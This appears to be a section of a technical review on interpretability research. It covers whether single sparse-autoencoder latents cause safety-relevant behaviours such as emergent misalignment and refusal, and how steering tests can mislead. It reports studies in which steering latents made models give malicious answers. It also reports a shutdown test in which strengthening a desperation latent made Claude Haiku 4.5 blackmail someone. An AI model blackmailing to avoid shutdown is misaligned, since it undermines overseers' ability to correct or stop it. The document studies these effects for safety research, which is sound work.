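The strongest evidence that single latents can cause a safety-relevant behaviour comes from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona latent partly by how strongly it steered GPT-4o. They first steered with the same strength for all 1,000 candidate latents, then adjusted the strength for each latent so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent.

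Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned, misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The latent also fits its name fairly well on ordinary text, where it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without limits.

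The effects measured on the prompts used for selection are probably somewhat too large. But the researchers also steered on a broader set of questions, where the ten latents had different effects. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour. The ten directions were more similar to one another than random latents are, but they were not identical. The toxic persona latent therefore strongly causes one kind of misalignment but only partly explains what the fine-tuned models did.

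Vetter and colleagues repeated the approach on four open-weight models. They read descriptions of the latents that fine-tuning had shifted most and chose about 30 candidates per model. About 20% of the candidates could make a well-behaved model misaligned with at most 10% of its replies incoherent. The most effective, a latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad data had made at most 35% of answers misaligned in any of their models.

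As a stricter control than a random direction, they also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from those whose activations fine-tuning had shifted most. Even at each latent's best strength, steering with these produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen latents. A large shift in activation was therefore not enough to make a latent a cause of misaligned answers. Choosing latents by their descriptions helped, but most of the chosen ones failed too.

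*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports similar results using a dictionary designed to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Adding one latent's direction to the original model induced misalignment. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, though this effect was weaker.

Vetter and colleagues found that inducing misalignment and removing it can require different latents. The latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably repair models fine-tuned on different subjects. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method for preventing emergent misalignment, therefore sensibly screens each candidate latent by testing whether it can induce misbehaviour in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one.

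Testing only whether a latent can repair a misaligned model can single out one that has nothing to do with malice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell furthest seems to represent the plain, explanatory tone of an ordinary assistant. Raising its activation brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of replies incoherent. But lowering many of the most effective of these latents did little to make the original model misbehave. They seem to protect against misalignment without driving it.

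### Selection rules disagree about what to steer

In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, a latent's rank by activation shift did not predict how well it steered the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared ranking latents by activation shift with ranking them by attribution. They took a model that had become misaligned after training on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of replies, each with one good and one bad reply to the same prompt. For the attribution ranking, they measured how much more each latent contributed to the bad replies than to the good ones. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation shift, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, in which a model wrongly endorses a user's beliefs.

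The same latent ranked highest by attribution for both behaviours, and it also induced each of them most strongly. Its top examples were heated political commentary, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme language, so the researchers called it the "provocative" latent. Someone who had studied only one of the behaviours could easily have named it after that behaviour.

How easily people can understand a feature is also a weak guide to how useful it is for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who are not the OpenAI team, trained 90 SAEs on three models for *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They scored interpretability by testing whether a language model could use descriptions of latents to predict which texts would activate them. To score steering, they had another model judge whether the steered replies expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction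 and read fluently.

The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the negative value could easily be chance. Keeping only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering a great deal but reduced the overall correlation to about zero. These figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so we can't tell from them how often the most interpretable latent for a concept is also the best one to steer.

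Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied how to choose latents from a dictionary for steering in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. A common method takes the 100 highest-scoring latents and steers with a weighted sum of their directions. Liu and colleagues replaced the lower half of this list with 50 latents drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some mixed lists steered better than the original. That alone is modest evidence, since the best of 32 draws will often look good by luck.

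In their other, more informative test, they kept high-scoring latents and filled the remaining places with lower-scoring ones whose directions were similar. Across four selection rules, three tasks and two models, this raised the success rate by 0 to 4.5 percentage points (median 1.2). In a separate comparison, filling the places with random latents from the same pool did worse than the ordinary ranking. Similar neighbours can therefore be as useful for steering as latents with better scores, probably because splitting has spread one concept over several latents. However, the gains are small, and the experiment shows the value of neighbours within a large group, not as replacements for a single latent.

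A latent's direction can help predict how much steering it needs to change a model's behaviour. Khan and colleagues measured the smallest steering strength at which a latent raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents whose directions were similar to many others in the dictionary tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B at one layer, but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict the required strength among the latents that worked.

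This pattern arises because steering with a latent in a crowded region also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one also adds 2 units along the other. In the Gemma model, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of latents that were hard to steer. Part of the effect that a researcher attributes to the chosen latent may therefore come from its neighbours' directions. Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents are also more likely to reappear when someone retrains the dictionary, so neither easy steering nor reappearance is good evidence that such a latent is special.

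Looking at what a latent connects to can also help identify whether it drives the model's behaviour. Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the correct one's position from 0 for first place to 1 for last. With only the top text examples, the score was 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random ordering. Adding the later latents to which each candidate connects most strongly improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each candidate promotes brought it to 0.355.

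They also tried the approach on latents for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which an AI system could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised that it was being tested and refused. Strengthening one latent made it blackmail, but strengthening the other candidates did not. The effective latent connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents about describing it. The method is promising but still far from reliable, because it has been tried on so few groups and only one safety example.

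### Many latents can pass the same test

A successful intervention is evidence that a latent can influence a behaviour, but it is little evidence about whether other latents could do the same. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, 88 of 100 shortlisted latents in Gemma 2 2B each raised the refusal rate by at least ten points at some steering strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 shortlisted latents did, so a paper could have presented any one of them as "the refusal latent" and supported it with a successful steering experiment. The researchers had already screened these latents for a link to harmful requests and some effect on the output, but they did not report how many randomly chosen latents would pass.

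A simple model shows why so many latents can succeed. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal when the activation is far enough along a direction w, and the activation for one request is 2 units short of that threshold. Adding α units of a latent's direction moves the activation along w by α times the cosine similarity between that direction and w.

| Latent | Cosine similarity with w | Strength needed |
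|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| B, a near-duplicate of A | 0.45 | 4.4 |
| C, only loosely related | 0.10 | 20 |

If the researcher adjusts the strength separately for each latent, A and B both pass, and C passes too if the text stays coherent at a strength of 20. Comparing all three at a strength of 4 would exclude C, but B would still move the activation 90% as far as A. Latents don't need to be near-duplicates to have the same effect. In Kazei's study, the directions of latent 2191 and a dense probe were 81 degrees apart, yet pushing along either one produced responses that opened with a refusal.

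Removal can fail in the opposite way, by making a real cause look unimportant. Suppose the model refuses when the activation is more than 2 units along w, and A and B each contribute 3. Removing either one leaves 3, so the model still refuses unless both are removed. A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Joad and colleagues cite a related finding that some refusal latents stayed inactive until researchers suppressed earlier ones.

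To show that one latent is the only cause, researchers would therefore need to compare it with its closest rivals at equal strength and also remove them together. The successful case in Lee and colleagues' study, which concerned names in Llama 3.1 8B, comes closest to this. None of 20 other latents from the same dictionary had a comparable effect. But those 20 were chosen at random from about 33,000, so they would almost certainly have missed any near-duplicate.
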